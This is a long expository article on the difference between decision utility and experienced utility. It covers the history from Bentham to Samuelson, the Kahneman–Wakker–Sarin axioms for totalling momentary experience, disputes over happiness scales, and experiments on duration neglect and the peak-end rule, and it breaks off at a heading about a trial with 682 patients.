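# Decision utility and experienced utility: what people choose, what they enjoy, and which defines welfare

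## Two meanings of utility in economics

In economics and decision theory, the utility of an outcome is a number that represents how much the outcome is worth to a person. The word has had two senses. For the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) and the economists who followed him, utility was pleasure and freedom from pain, so the utility of a meal depended on how the meal felt to the person eating it. Present-day economists usually mean a number that accounts for what a person chooses. If someone chooses soup over salad, the soup has the higher utility for that person, even if they would have enjoyed the salad more. The two senses rank outcomes the same way as long as people choose what they will enjoy most. Psychologists have found cases in which people do not, and economists and philosophers disagree about which sense, if either, defines welfare.

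Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary patient who has profound amnesia. He has two toasters in his kitchen. The right one works normally, but the left one gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and snatches his hand away, so there is little doubt that it hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no reason to avoid the left toaster and is indifferent between the two.

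Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, inferred from those choices. The two toasters have the same decision utility for this patient. Experienced utility is how good or bad an outcome feels to the person experiencing it, and it differs greatly between the toasters because one of them shocks him. An economist who had only a record of which toaster he used each morning would conclude that the shock does not make him worse off.

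Most outcomes last longer than a shock. Kahneman and colleagues mention a medical procedure, and a safari in Kenya together with the evenings spent later showing slides and telling stories about it. They need four more concepts to discuss outcomes like these.

| Notion | What it measures | Who reports it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant utility | How good or bad one moment feels | The person living through the moment; physiological signs can supplement the report | At that moment |
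| Total utility | The value of a whole episode, computed from its moments by a stated rule, usually a sum over time | Nobody; a researcher computes it from the instant utilities | Once the record of the episode is complete |
| Remembered utility | A person's overall evaluation of an episode | The person who went through it | After the episode has ended |
| Predicted utility | A person's belief about how an outcome will feel | The person considering it | Beforehand |

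When the patient uses the left-hand toaster, his instant utility drops sharply, which lowers the total utility of his breakfast. His remembered utility the next day doesn't reflect the drop, so his predicted utility is the same for both toasters, and he chooses as if they were equally good. Total utility differs from the other three kinds because computing it requires a decision about how moments ought to add up. Kahneman and colleagues derive their rule for this from a set of axioms. Instant, remembered and predicted utility are facts about a person that a researcher can try to record.

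### From pleasure to preference

Bentham saw no need for separate words for the two meanings of utility. He called pleasure and pain the "sovereign masters" of mankind, and he meant both that they determine what people do and that they show what people ought to do. He also proposed using money to measure pleasure. If a man is equally willing to have a pleasure that money buys or one that it does not, the two pleasures count as equal. Bentham therefore treated choice as evidence of pleasure.

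The most determined attempt to make this exact came from the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth (1845–1926). Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, reconstructs the project from Edgeworth's first book, which appeared in 1877. Edgeworth borrowed from psychophysics, the experimental study of how sensation grows with a physical stimulus, and wrote the pleasure of any sentient being as

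π = k × (f(y) − f(β))

Here y is the amount of stimulus the being receives, which depends on its share of material resources, and β is the threshold below which it feels no pleasure. The function f rises with the stimulus, but more and more slowly. The factor k is the being's capacity for pleasure, so a being with a larger k gets more pleasure from the same stimulus. Edgeworth then looked for the division of a fixed stock of stimulus that maximizes total pleasure.

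As Baccini points out, the formula describes how much a being feels. The being does not maximize this quantity when it chooses, and the formula does not use observations of anyone's choices. Because the quantity is an amount of feeling, Edgeworth could compare it between beings and add it up, and he did. He ranked beings' capacities for pleasure by their place in evolution, held that Mr. Pongo, a gorilla famous at the time, should not count for one in the total, and applied the same reasoning to human races, sexes and classes. In 1881 he imagined an instrument that would continuously record the intensity of a person's pleasure.

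William Stanley Jevons, another founder of the pleasure-based theory of demand, saw no need for sums of this kind. In an 1871 passage reprinted in Levy and Peart's *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (2016), he wrote that every mind is inscrutable to every other. He did not think this hindered the theory, because a buyer weighs his own motives only against each other. A theory of what he buys therefore does not need to compare his feelings with anyone else's.

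In the following decades, economists came to see relying on even a single buyer's feelings as a weakness. *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (Hands, 2007) sets out the standard history of this change before challenging it, and notes that economists had valued observation all along. John Stuart Mill was a thorough empiricist who accepted introspection, the inspection of one's own mind, as a form of observation. By the early twentieth century most scientists no longer did, so a theory resting on inner feelings lost its evidence. In 1915 the economist Eugen Slutsky concluded that economics needed to be completely independent of psychological assumptions.

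The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had already shown how to get it. He replaced the quantity of pleasure with a scale of preferences, which only ranks the things a person might have. Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 reproduce her choices, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. Any numbers in the same order predict the same behavior, so her choices among these drinks don't show whether she likes coffee slightly or vastly more than tea. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal because only the order of the numbers carries information. John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen, who brought Pareto's idea into English-language economics in 1934, stressed that this was a demonstrated result, not just a change in taste. An economist can construct a person's ranking from observable behavior, but can't derive one particular utility function from that ranking.

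In *The road not taken*, Bruni and Sugden (2007) describe the result as a science of rational choice, separate from the theoretical and experimental psychology on which economics had until then rested. Pareto had to assume that people's preferences are consistent and stable, and he could no longer use psychology to defend the assumption. This did not trouble Lionel Robbins, who thought the ordinal theory had removed "the last vestiges of psychological hedonism" from economics. He also denied that comparisons of one person's well-being with another's had scientific standing.

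In a 1938 article in *Economica*, Paul Samuelson argued that economists had not fully removed psychology from utility theory. Once utility no longer stood for a feeling, he argued, using it to explain behavior was circular, since saying that a man bought coffee because it had more utility for him only repeats that he bought it. The objection also applied to the ordinal theorists' indifference curves, which join combinations of goods among which a person has no preference, and which the theorists assumed bend in a certain way. If economists cannot learn by introspection how much pleasure a good gives, it is hard to see how they could learn the shape of the curves that way.

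Samuelson's alternative became known as revealed preference, the practice of inferring what people prefer from what they choose. For example, a shopper with ten dollars finds apples and pears at a dollar each and buys eight apples and two pears. Five of each would have cost the same, so the purchase reveals a preference for the basket with more apples. Later, apples fall to 50 cents and pears rise to $1.50, and the shopper spends ten dollars on five of each. This contradicts the earlier purchase, because eight apples and two pears would now have cost only seven dollars. The theory's central requirement is that shoppers do not reverse themselves in this way, and it applies whether or not they like pears.

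Historians differ over how radical Samuelson meant to be. In the standard account that Hands summarizes, revealed preference completes economists' escape from psychology. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds instead that Samuelson advocated ordinal utility from about mid-1938, and that the familiar picture of a young man out to abolish the concept of utility is misleading. On either reading, utility summarizes choices. Expected utility theory, whose rise Moscati dates to 1945–1955 in a handbook survey, brought back utility numbers with meaningful differences between them, but economists infer these numbers from choices between gambles, not from feelings.

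### Two arguments against the older sense

Kahneman and colleagues identify two standard arguments for rejecting experienced utility. The first is that nobody can observe or measure what another person feels. The second is that doing so is unnecessary, because rational people who want to enjoy themselves will choose what they enjoy, so their choices already contain all the information about the utility of outcomes.

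The three authors answer the argument from measurement with evidence from psychophysics, the field Edgeworth had drawn on. How loud a noise seems, or how warm a hand feels, is as private as pain, yet psychologists have long measured both. The intensity people report tends to rise with the physical stimulus along a similar curve from one person to the next, and this is also true of the pleasantness of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. This is decent evidence that the reports track something orderly, but weaker evidence that a seven on one person's scale feels like a seven on another's, which Edgeworth's grand total would require. But Jevons's point favors experienced utility here, because a researcher who wants to find out whether a man's choices serve his own enjoyment only has to compare that man's feelings with each other.

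The argument from rationality relies on a psychological assumption, that people can foresee how their options will feel, and it applies only to people who are seeking enjoyment when they choose. The amnesic patient lacks this foresight. A different man might keep using a toaster that shocks him because it belonged to his mother. He would not be making a mistake, because he wants something besides avoiding pain. The two arguments are also hard to reconcile, because an economist who holds that feelings cannot be observed cannot check that choices follow them.

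A separate measure of experience makes it possible to test whether people maximize utility. When economists infer utility from choices alone, anyone who chooses consistently maximizes utility by definition. Economists can then detect a shopper who contradicts himself over pears, but not a person who chooses consistently but badly, like the patient who is indifferent between the toasters. Suppose instead that a researcher records the patient's instant utility on mornings with each toaster, computes the two totals and compares them with what he chose. This comparison can show that a person fails to maximize utility, and in this patient's case it does.

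Kahneman and colleagues complain that economists had treated utility maximization as a fixed assumption for interpreting other facts, without testing it. They guess that it will prove a good approximation in many situations and fail severely in others. They report failures among people with ordinary memories, including an experiment in which most participants chose to repeat the longer of two painful immersions in cold water. They call these findings illustrative because they come from a narrow range of situations.

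### Consumer sovereignty and a reservation

The argument from rationality also supports a political principle, consumer sovereignty, which holds that people's own choices settle what is good for them, so officials and experts have no standing to correct those choices. Pareto had made a similar point against the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who maintained that people who look after others enjoy life more. In his answer, which Levy and Peart reprint, Pareto said that a man who has tried sharing his chicken and prefers to eat the whole of it himself may be wicked, but nobody can prove to him by logic that he enjoyed sharing more. Pareto concluded that the individual is the sole judge of what he likes or dislikes.

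That seems right about the chicken. But Pareto's man has eaten both meals, remembers them, and is reporting a sensation. The amnesic patient judges the shock just as well while it lasts, but by the next morning, when he has to choose, he has forgotten his judgment. This matters for consumer sovereignty because it is a principle about choosing.

Kahneman and colleagues ask whether the patient's preferences should be respected anyway. They ask the same about normal people, because they think the difference between him and everyone else may be smaller than economists assume. They say they are not arguing for paternalism, the practice of overriding people's choices for their own good. They dispute one common argument against it, that people should be left alone because they generally know what is good for them. They find a sounder defense in the value of freedom and the risk that those with coercive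 power will abuse it, since this defense does not depend on people choosing well.

"Back to Bentham?" adopts a hedonic reading of utility without endorsing Bentham's view that pleasure and pain are the sovereign masters of human action. It limits its analysis to cases where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion" for evaluating outcomes. It holds that such cases certainly exist, though they do not include everything that matters to people. This condition limits what any measurement can establish. A record of instant utility can show that breakfast hurts the patient more when he uses the left-hand toaster, but concluding that he is worse off requires a further judgment. That judgment is easy here because the shock gains him nothing, but it is much harder to make about a painful climb or a difficult vocation.

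The paper leaves open what would justify such a judgment. Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, proposes two conditions. The first is comprehensiveness: the measure must capture everything that bears on how the person feels at a given moment. A pain scale used during a medical procedure may miss fear, hope or even curiosity. The second is personal independence: the episode would contribute the same amount to any life in which it occurred. Read could not think of an episode that clearly passes, and he suspects that the set of cases Kahneman and colleagues had in mind may be very small, short of measuring an entire life. The toaster comes closer than most because the patient forgets the shock by the next day, so it has little chance to change anything else in his life. People with working memories go on dreading, retelling and learning from what happened to them.

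## Experienced utility: from moments to a total

To compare how two episodes felt overall, a researcher needs a record of how each moment felt and a rule for combining the moments into a total. Instruments can help with the record, but they cannot determine whether an hour of mild pain is worse than ten minutes of severe pain. Kahneman and colleagues therefore proposed conditions that they thought any sensible rule should meet, and proved which rules meet them.

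### Recording how moments feel

People can rate their feelings while an episode is under way. In a 1993 experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, participants watched short plotless films, some pleasant (a coral reef) and some unpleasant (an amputation), and moved a sliding knob to show how they felt from moment to moment. Patients at a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. Rating an experience might change it, but in several studies doing so made little or no difference to how people evaluated the episode afterwards.

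For 53 of the colonoscopy patients, an observer in the room estimated the discomfort instead of the patient. A summary of the observer's estimates correlated 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations, compared with 0.67 for patients who rated themselves. An observer can evidently follow this kind of pain quite well.

People can't keep adjusting a sliding knob all day, so researchers also use less demanding methods. In experience sampling, people carry a beeper and record how they feel whenever it goes off, which leaves gaps but requires almost no memory. In the day reconstruction method, respondents divide the previous day into episodes, such as the drive to work or lunch with a friend, and rate how they felt during each. This covers a whole day without interrupting it, but the ratings are estimates of instant utility made from memory.

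Each method yields a utility profile, a function u(t) that gives the level of instant utility at each time t, measured from the start of the episode. The profile does not record the date. If an outcome consists of several episodes, such as a safari and the slide shows that follow it, the researcher joins their profiles end to end and leaves out the time in between. Joining them this way already assumes that an hour at a given level of utility counts the same whenever it happens.

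For their main result, Kahneman and colleagues need the ratings to show only which of two moments felt better, and which moments felt neither good nor bad. To defend the idea of a neutral point, they describe a person who puts each hand in a separate pail of warm water, one warmer than the other, and eventually reports that both hands feel neither hot nor cold. Different temperatures have led to the same neutral sensation, and they expect that different circumstances can likewise lead to the same neutral point between pleasure and pain.

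Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, doubts that the neutral point stays the same outside short experiments. A woman who becomes rich enough to eat caviar may stop enjoying tuna. Her lower rating for tuna would be correct, so this alone is no problem for the measure. It would be a problem if the feeling she rates as zero also changed.

### The axioms and the theorems

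In the table below, u, w and z are profiles, and u & w is the profile u followed by w. The sign ≽ means "has at least as high a total as", ≻ means "has a higher total than", and ~ means "has the same total as". A bold **0** is a profile that stays at zero throughout.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Neutral periods | Attaching a neutral period to a profile leaves its total unchanged | u & **0** ~ u ~ **0** & u |
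| 2. Monotonicity in instant utility | Raising any moment never lowers the total | If u(t) ≥ w(t) at every t, then u ≽ w |
| 3. Monotonicity in total utility | Replacing a part by a better part raises the total | If u ≻ w, then u & z ≻ w & z and z & u ≻ z & w; likewise with ≽ |
| 4. Cardinality | Equal increments for equal times leave the order of two profiles unchanged | If u ≽ w, then (u raised by c during A) ≽ (w raised by c during B), where A and B are equally long |

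The first theorem concerns Axioms 1 to 3, along with a technical condition of continuity. A ranking of profiles satisfies them if and only if there is a function v, which never decreases and has v(0) = 0, such that the profiles rank in the order of

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

The researcher applies a function v to each rating and adds up the results over time. This function may stretch some parts of the rating scale and compress others. Only one v fits a given ranking, apart from the choice of unit.

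The second theorem puts Axiom 4 in the place of Axiom 3. The conversion then drops out, and profiles rank in the order of

U = ∫ u(t) dt

This is the area between the curve and the zero line. Edgeworth wanted to calculate it from the recordings of his imaginary instrument.

To prove the first theorem, Kahneman and colleagues divide the longest possible profile into at least three equal intervals, with utility constant within each. They use Axioms 1 and 3 to show that the ranking of early intervals does not depend on the late ones, and vice versa. A 1968 result by the economist W. M. Gorman then gives a total of the form V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ), with a separate function for each interval's utility level x. By Axiom 1, a profile with one interval at level x and the rest neutral has the same total wherever that interval falls, so all the functions must be the same. Dividing that function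 by the length of an interval gives v, and as the intervals get shorter, the sum becomes an integral.

The total therefore depends only on how long a person spends at each level of utility, so reordering the moments of an episode does not change it, and adding a wholly unpleasant period never raises it. Remembered utility does not follow this total. An episode's length has little effect on remembered utility (duration neglect), which can even improve when a period of milder pain is added to the end of a painful episode.

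### How much the scale decides

Suppose one episode lasts two hours at −1 and another lasts half an hour at −3. If v(u) = u, the long episode totals −2 and the short one totals −1.5, so the short one is less bad. If instead v(−1) = −1 and v(−3) = −5, the long episode still totals −2, but the short one totals −2.5 and is worse. Both versions of v satisfy Axioms 1 to 3. The episodes tie when v(−3) is four times v(−1), because the long one lasts four times as long.

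So Axioms 1 to 3 alone don't determine which of these episodes a person should prefer to have had. Somebody has to judge how much duration makes up for a given intensity. Mitrouchev explains that if an observer decides one minute at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3, then v(−5) has to be twice v(−3), and enough such comparisons determine the rest of the conversion. Kahneman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to episodes that mix pleasure and pain. Ten minutes of pleasure followed by fifty minutes of discomfort has a positive total only if the pleasure, after conversion, is on average more than five times as intense as the discomfort.

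The position of zero also matters. Suppose all the ratings in the first example were one point too low. The corrected episodes are two hours at 0 and half an hour at −2. With v(u) = u, their totals are 0 and −1, so the long episode is now better. The error would cancel out if the two episodes were the same length.

Some comparisons do not depend on v. One painful episode is at least as bad as another if, for every level of pain, it includes at least as much time at or above that level. In the cold-water experiment, the longer immersion contained all of the shorter one plus half a minute of milder pain, so it was worse under every v.

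### Separability

Axiom 3 makes periods of time separable, so one period's contribution does not depend on what comes before or after it. Kahneman and colleagues admit that this would be unreasonable as a claim about events. For example, whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for the better afternoon depends on whether a person spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. They answer that a profile consists of feelings rather than events, so if tennis makes the walk more tiring, the walk's rating is already lower.

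Mitrouchev objects with the example of John, who plays football and then drinks a beer. John rates the game at 6, because he is looking forward to the beer, and the beer at 7, because it follows so much effort. If he drinks the beer first, he rates it at 5 and the game at −3, because he has to run around on a full stomach. The totals are 13 and 2, so the order seems to matter a great deal. But the axioms allow John's feelings to differ between the two cases. They only require that a 6 followed by a 7 has the same total as a 7 followed by a 6.

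In a 2000 paper that Mitrouchev discusses, Kahneman tried to isolate this requirement. Suppose a man unexpectedly wins $500, then $10,000, and then suddenly dies. This order is better for him than the reverse, because the small prize is more enjoyable when it comes first. But if we know only that he had two pleasures just before he died, one much greater than the other, Kahneman saw no compelling reason to care which came first. Mitrouchev questions what the death adds to the argument. Presumably it prevents the man from remembering the pleasures later, so that nothing outside the two moments can affect the comparison.

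Mitrouchev suggests treating episodes as separable only when enough time lies between them, since a game on one day has little effect on a beer the next week. This is good advice for a researcher who wants to measure an episode once and use the number again elsewhere. Read's condition of personal independence, that an episode would contribute the same amount to any life, serves the same purpose. The theorem itself requires less, because it allows an episode to alter every later moment of a life, provided that the profile is long enough to record the changes. For a serious medical procedure, that could mean years of measurement, which would also capture the effects of other events.

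Read's other condition, comprehensiveness, requires a single number to cover everything about how a moment feels, whether the moment involves a stubbed toe or a humiliating rebuke. According to Mitrouchev, Kahneman assumed that the brain continuously evaluates whether things are going well or badly, and that a single value adequately summarizes this evaluation. Kahneman called the second assumption a "tolerable oversimplification". He thought comparing physical and emotional pain was difficult but possible, much like comparing the loudness of sounds that differ in pitch, and he regarded the matter as ultimately empirical. Mitrouchev suspects that it is partly philosophical, and asks whether any evidence could make the taste of chocolate comparable with the sadness of the person eating it.

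### Time neutrality

Economists usually allow people to discount the future, giving a later benefit less weight merely because it is later. Kahneman and colleagues think this seems natural to economists because they study decisions, and people always decide at a particular time. But anyone with the complete profile of an episode can compute its total utility on any date, and Kahneman and colleagues see no reason why the early moments should count for more or less than the late ones.

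Mitrouchev objects with the example of a man whose enjoyment is −2 when he gets up for work and 7 when he plays with his cat in the evening. The man might care more about the evening and want it to count for more. If that is because he enjoys it more, the 7 already reflects this, and an extra weight would count his enjoyment twice. A man who enjoys two hours equally but still wants one to count for more is a harder case.

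Mitrouchev sets out the philosopher Derek Parfit's answer to this case. Parfit imagines a man who is indifferent to pains that will fall on a Tuesday but cares equally about all his other future pains. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse pain, and he thinks the same of someone who cares half as much about anything more than a year away. Parfit accepts that a person may have a reason to choose greater pain, such as penance or a wish to become tougher. Mitrouchev asks whether rational people always need reasons for such preferences. Even if they don't, a preference about when to have a pleasure does not seem to change how much pleasure there is.

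### The shape of a life

Time neutrality is easier to accept for a medical procedure than for a whole life. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, then moves through early setbacks to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins in bliss and ends in misery. Each moment in one life has a counterpart of equal well-being in the other, so the sums are equal. Velleman expects most people to find the improving life better. His argument requires only that this judgment be reasonable to consider, not that it be right. If a life's value were the sum of its momentary well-being, the equal sums would rule the judgment out from the start.

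A defender of the sum can reply that people don't accept the terms of the example. They may imagine that an adult's joys and miseries are more intense than a child's, which would make the sums differ. Velleman doubts this. He thinks people would explain their preference by saying that a life that gets better is better than a life that gets worse, though he offers no survey. He also objects that adding would make every unhappy year of childhood permanently lower the best total a life could reach, yet readers of a biography don't finish the early chapters thinking that its subject is already "fifteen years in the hole."

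The shape of a life hypothesis is the view that an upward slope makes a life better. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, finds it plausible and first asks what would best explain it. If only the slope mattered, a modified formula could add a bonus for rising profiles. Velleman's explanation rules this out, because he thinks what matters is what an event means in the story of a life. In his view, a politician who could have ten years of success either in his thirties or in his fifties, and knew nothing else about his life, would probably not care which. The politician would care if the later success were the reward for a long struggle.

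Velleman compares two lives that each include ten troubled years of marriage. In the first, the marriage ends in divorce and a happy second marriage follows at once. In the second, the same marriage becomes happy. Velleman stipulates that the person is equally well off at each corresponding moment in both lives, but he judges the second life better because he regards the bad years as a dead loss in the first and as the foundation of later happiness in the second. The two lives have identical profiles of well-being, so any formula that uses only the profile must score them equally. This objection is deeper than the one about slopes, which concerns only how to combine the moments.

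Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, defend the position that Velleman attacks. They define atomism by three claims: well-being at a moment is more basic than well-being over a life, momentary well-being does not depend on facts about other times, and the order of episodes does not affect the total. They respond to worries about narrative and the relations between moments by developing a general account of momentary well-being on which the value of a life still depends only on its moments.

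Kahneman and colleagues have a simpler defense. They propose a total of experienced utility, and they say that experience is not always the relevant criterion. Pleasure could add up as they describe even if the goodness of a life does not. Velleman's example of the marriages also depends heavily on his stipulation. Someone who thinks she wasted ten years will usually regret it now and then, and a long enough profile will include that regret. The objection is therefore stronger for whole lives than for the short episodes in the experiments.

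### The dispute over happiness scales

Large surveys measure happiness more crudely than a sliding knob does. Respondents may have only three options, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Suppose a researcher codes these as 3, 2 and 1. Everyone in group A is pretty happy, so its average is 2. In group B, 40 percent are very happy and 60 percent are not too happy, so its average is 1.8. If the researcher instead codes "very happy" as 5, on the view that it represents a much better state, group B's average rises to 2.6, which is higher than group A's. The researcher can't tell from the answers alone which coding is right.

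Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, show how general the problem is. Ranking the average happiness of two groups without assumptions about how happiness is distributed requires conditions that they consider unlikely ever to hold. The standard statistical models assume a distribution, but even then the ranking is secure only if happiness varies by exactly the same amount in both groups. Using transformations that they consider plausible, they reversed the standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research. According to their working paper *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* (2018), these include the effects of marriage, children and disability, the comparison of countries, and the apparent dip in happiness in middle age. They also tested whether different groups translate their feelings into answers in the same way, and consistently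 found that the groups do not.

Some methods, such as comparing medians, avoid part of the problem. The median respondent in group A is pretty happy and the median respondent in group B is not too happy, and stretching the scale cannot change that order. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) review other proposals in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. Liu and Netzer (2023) suggested using response times, because people tend to answer faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two answers. Kaiser and Vendrik (2023) traced the reversals to factors whose effects differ across levels of happiness. If a factor makes people more likely to answer above each boundary on the scale, its effect stays positive under any recoding.

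How much distortion to expect depends on how people use the scales. Kaiser and Lepinteur measure distortion with a number C, the standard deviation of the gaps between neighboring answers divided by its largest possible value. C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. In their experiments, many people used the scales with equal or nearly equal gaps, and extreme departures were rare. They also reanalyzed 73 papers on well-being from leading economics journals, with about 28,000 estimated effects. Some transformation within the plausible range could reverse the sign of roughly 25 percent of the results. The share rose to about 60 percent if they allowed any transformation that preserved the order of the answers.

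This answers much of Bond and Lang's objection, though a quarter is not a small share. But Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the ratio between the effects of unemployment and income varied substantially even under mild distortions. Total utility depends on such ratios because it weighs intensity against duration. In the example of the two painful episodes, a distortion of C = 0.125 on a scale with steps at 0, −1, −2 and −3 is enough to make the episodes tie. Kaiser and Lepinteur describe scales with C = 0.1 as still fairly close to a straight line.

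Perfectly even use of the scale wouldn't establish Axiom 4 either. A patient might report pain on an exactly linear scale and still judge a minute of agony to be worse than the number of minutes of mild ache that equals it under the formula. Survey experiments can correct the ratings, but they can't settle how to weigh the intensity of suffering against its duration.

Comparisons between people raise a further difficulty, because one person's 70 may be another's 80. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked 3,358 online respondents questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Apart from random error, each respondent's answers were close to a linear transformation of everyone else's. Two numbers therefore describe how a person uses the scale: a shifter,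 which moves all the answers up or down, and a stretcher, which spreads them out or squeezes them together.

Correcting for these differences hardly changed the relationship between life satisfaction and demographic characteristics, but changed several of the results for anxiety. After a further correction for random error, measured inequality in well-being fell by more than half. The method removes only the differences in scale use that are common to many kinds of question, which the authors estimate make up about three fifths of the total. The work is still under revision. The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) contains two enthusiastic reviews, one by Kaiser, of what the authors call an interim version.

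A constant stretch multiplies all of a person's ratings by the same positive number, so it doesn't change the order of her episodes. A shift adds the same amount to every rating, which is more serious because it moves zero. Benjamin and colleagues found that nearly 90 percent of the variation between people in stretching persisted over a typical gap of seven weeks, but only about half of the variation in shifting did. Their scale ran from the lowest possible level to the highest, with no neutral point marked. Shifting might be more stable on a scale with a clear zero, which Kahneman and colleagues' rule requires whenever the episodes differ in length.

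## Remembered utility: how people judge an experience afterwards

Once an episode is over, its remembered utility often has more influence on what people do next than the feelings themselves, because the feelings have gone. Kahneman and colleagues point out that remembered utility is the only kind that people can learn from their own experience to maximize. Random errors of memory might cancel out over many choices, but the errors that Kahneman and his co-authors found follow a pattern. They summarized it as the peak-end rule:

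R ≈ (u_peak + u_end) / 2

Here R is remembered utility, u_peak is instant utility at the most intense moment of the episode, and u_end is instant utility at or near its end. The rule does not include the episode's length, so it implies duration neglect. Two episodes with the same peak and end should be remembered as equally good or bad, even if one lasts three times as long.

People can neglect duration without following the peak-end rule. Someone who judged an experience by the plain average of all its moments would neglect duration too, but would give no special weight to the peak or the ending. Some of the best-known experiments are better evidence for duration neglect than for the peak-end rule.

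### Films and colonoscopies

*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) reports the experiment with the plotless films and the sliding knob. The experiment used six pleasant and six unpleasant clips, each in a short version and one about three times as long. Each of 32 students saw the long version of half the clips and the short version of the rest. After each clip, the students marked a line to show how much pleasure or displeasure they had felt overall.

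Within each student's ratings, the combination of peak and end correlated with the overall judgment at an average of 0.78 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. With peak and end held constant, duration correlated with the overall judgment at 0.06 for pleasant clips and −0.02 for unpleasant ones.

Length did make some difference. Students rated the long unpleasant clips worse than the short ones, at 65 against 55 on a scale of 100. But their feelings also grew worse as these clips went on, and this accounts for the difference without any further effect of the extra time. With a pleasant clip of waves breaking on a beach, the average knob rating stayed positive throughout, so any sum of pleasure over time would be higher for the long version. Yet the long version scored 45 and the short one 51. Only 16 students rated each version, so this result alone proves little.

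For the unpleasant clips, the worst moment alone predicted the overall judgment better (0.76) than the worst and last moments together, and the last moment added almost nothing once the worst was known.

In a second experiment, 96 other students ranked the clips for a videotape meant to be as pleasant, or as little unpleasant, as possible for future viewers. "Back to Bentham?" describes these rankings as entirely unaffected by duration, which is too strong. Students who knew about the task beforehand ranked the long unpleasant clips about one place lower, out of eight, than the short ones, and students who ranked from memory put them about half a place lower. Both differences were statistically significant, although they could again be explained by feelings getting worse during the long clips.

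The colonoscopies at the Toronto hospital varied far more in length than the films, from 4 minutes to 69. The average of patients' worst and final pain ratings correlated 0.67 with their later evaluations, while duration correlated only 0.03. Kahneman and colleagues print graphs of two patients' pain. Patient A was in much more pain than Patient B when the examination stopped and remembered it as worse, although most people who look at the graphs think Patient B had the worse time. The doctors' opinions about whether a patient should have had more anesthetic were also almost unrelated to how long the procedure had taken.

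To explain these results, Fredrickson and Kahneman borrow the novelist Milan Kundera's remark that memory makes photographs, not films. On this account, people combine a few vivid moments into a representative one and judge the episode by how that moment feels, so the episode's length doesn't enter into the judgment. They may still remember how long it lasted. The students in the first experiment could tell the long clips from the short ones, and on average estimated them to be twice as long.

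### The cold-water experiment

If people judge by a representative moment, adding some milder pain to the end of a painful episode should make them remember it as less bad. An earlier study by Varey and Kahneman had found this effect in judgments about somebody else. Participants read discomfort ratings that a person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second is the same as the first with five more minutes of discomfort.

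Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would choose the extra pain for themselves. They recruited 32 male students and told them to expect three cold-water trials. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to about 15°C, which still hurt. Half the students had the short trial first. All the students rated their pain throughout both trials on a scale from 0 to 14. Seven minutes after the second trial, the experimenters asked which of the two they would repeat.

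Twenty-two of the 32 students (69 percent) chose the long trial. Of the 21 whose reported pain fell by at least two points in the last half minute, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the 11 whose pain fell less or not at all.

For the 21, mean pain was 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90 seconds. To compare the two ways of evaluating the trials, suppose that pain stayed at 8.5 for the whole first minute and then fell in a straight line. This ignores the time pain took to build up, but the first minute was the same in both trials. The short trial then contains 8.5 × 60 = 510 units of pain, and the extra half minute adds 30 × (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 193.5.

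| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain (level × seconds) | 510 | about 704 |
| Average of peak and end | 8.5 | 6.45 |
| Average over the whole trial | 8.5 | about 7.8 |

Total pain rises by 38 percent while the peak-end average falls by 24 percent, so the peak-end rule predicts the choice that most of these students made. But the plain average in the last row also falls, because the added half minute was milder than what came before. The experiment shows that people will choose more pain over less, but it can't show whether they were averaging just the peak and the end or every moment.

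Interviews turned up no sign that the students had a good reason for their choice. Nobody said he wanted to prove his endurance, and all the students pulled their hands out quickly once they were allowed to. One student muttered afterwards, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The students felt more relief after the short trial than after the long one, yet on average they reported, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. Six thought the long trial had been shorter and nine noticed no difference, so only a bare majority knew that it had lasted longer. Their answers about length had little to do with which trial they chose.

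Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel at the 60-second mark would have asked to keep his hand in the slowly warming water. The sample was small, at 32 young men, but 24 of 37 people made the same choice in a replication that left out the pain ratings. Later participants also preferred ten seconds of loud, unpleasant noise followed by four quieter seconds to the ten loud seconds alone. Their preference did not change over a series of ten decisions, so a little practice does not seem to correct it.

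### A trial with 682 patients

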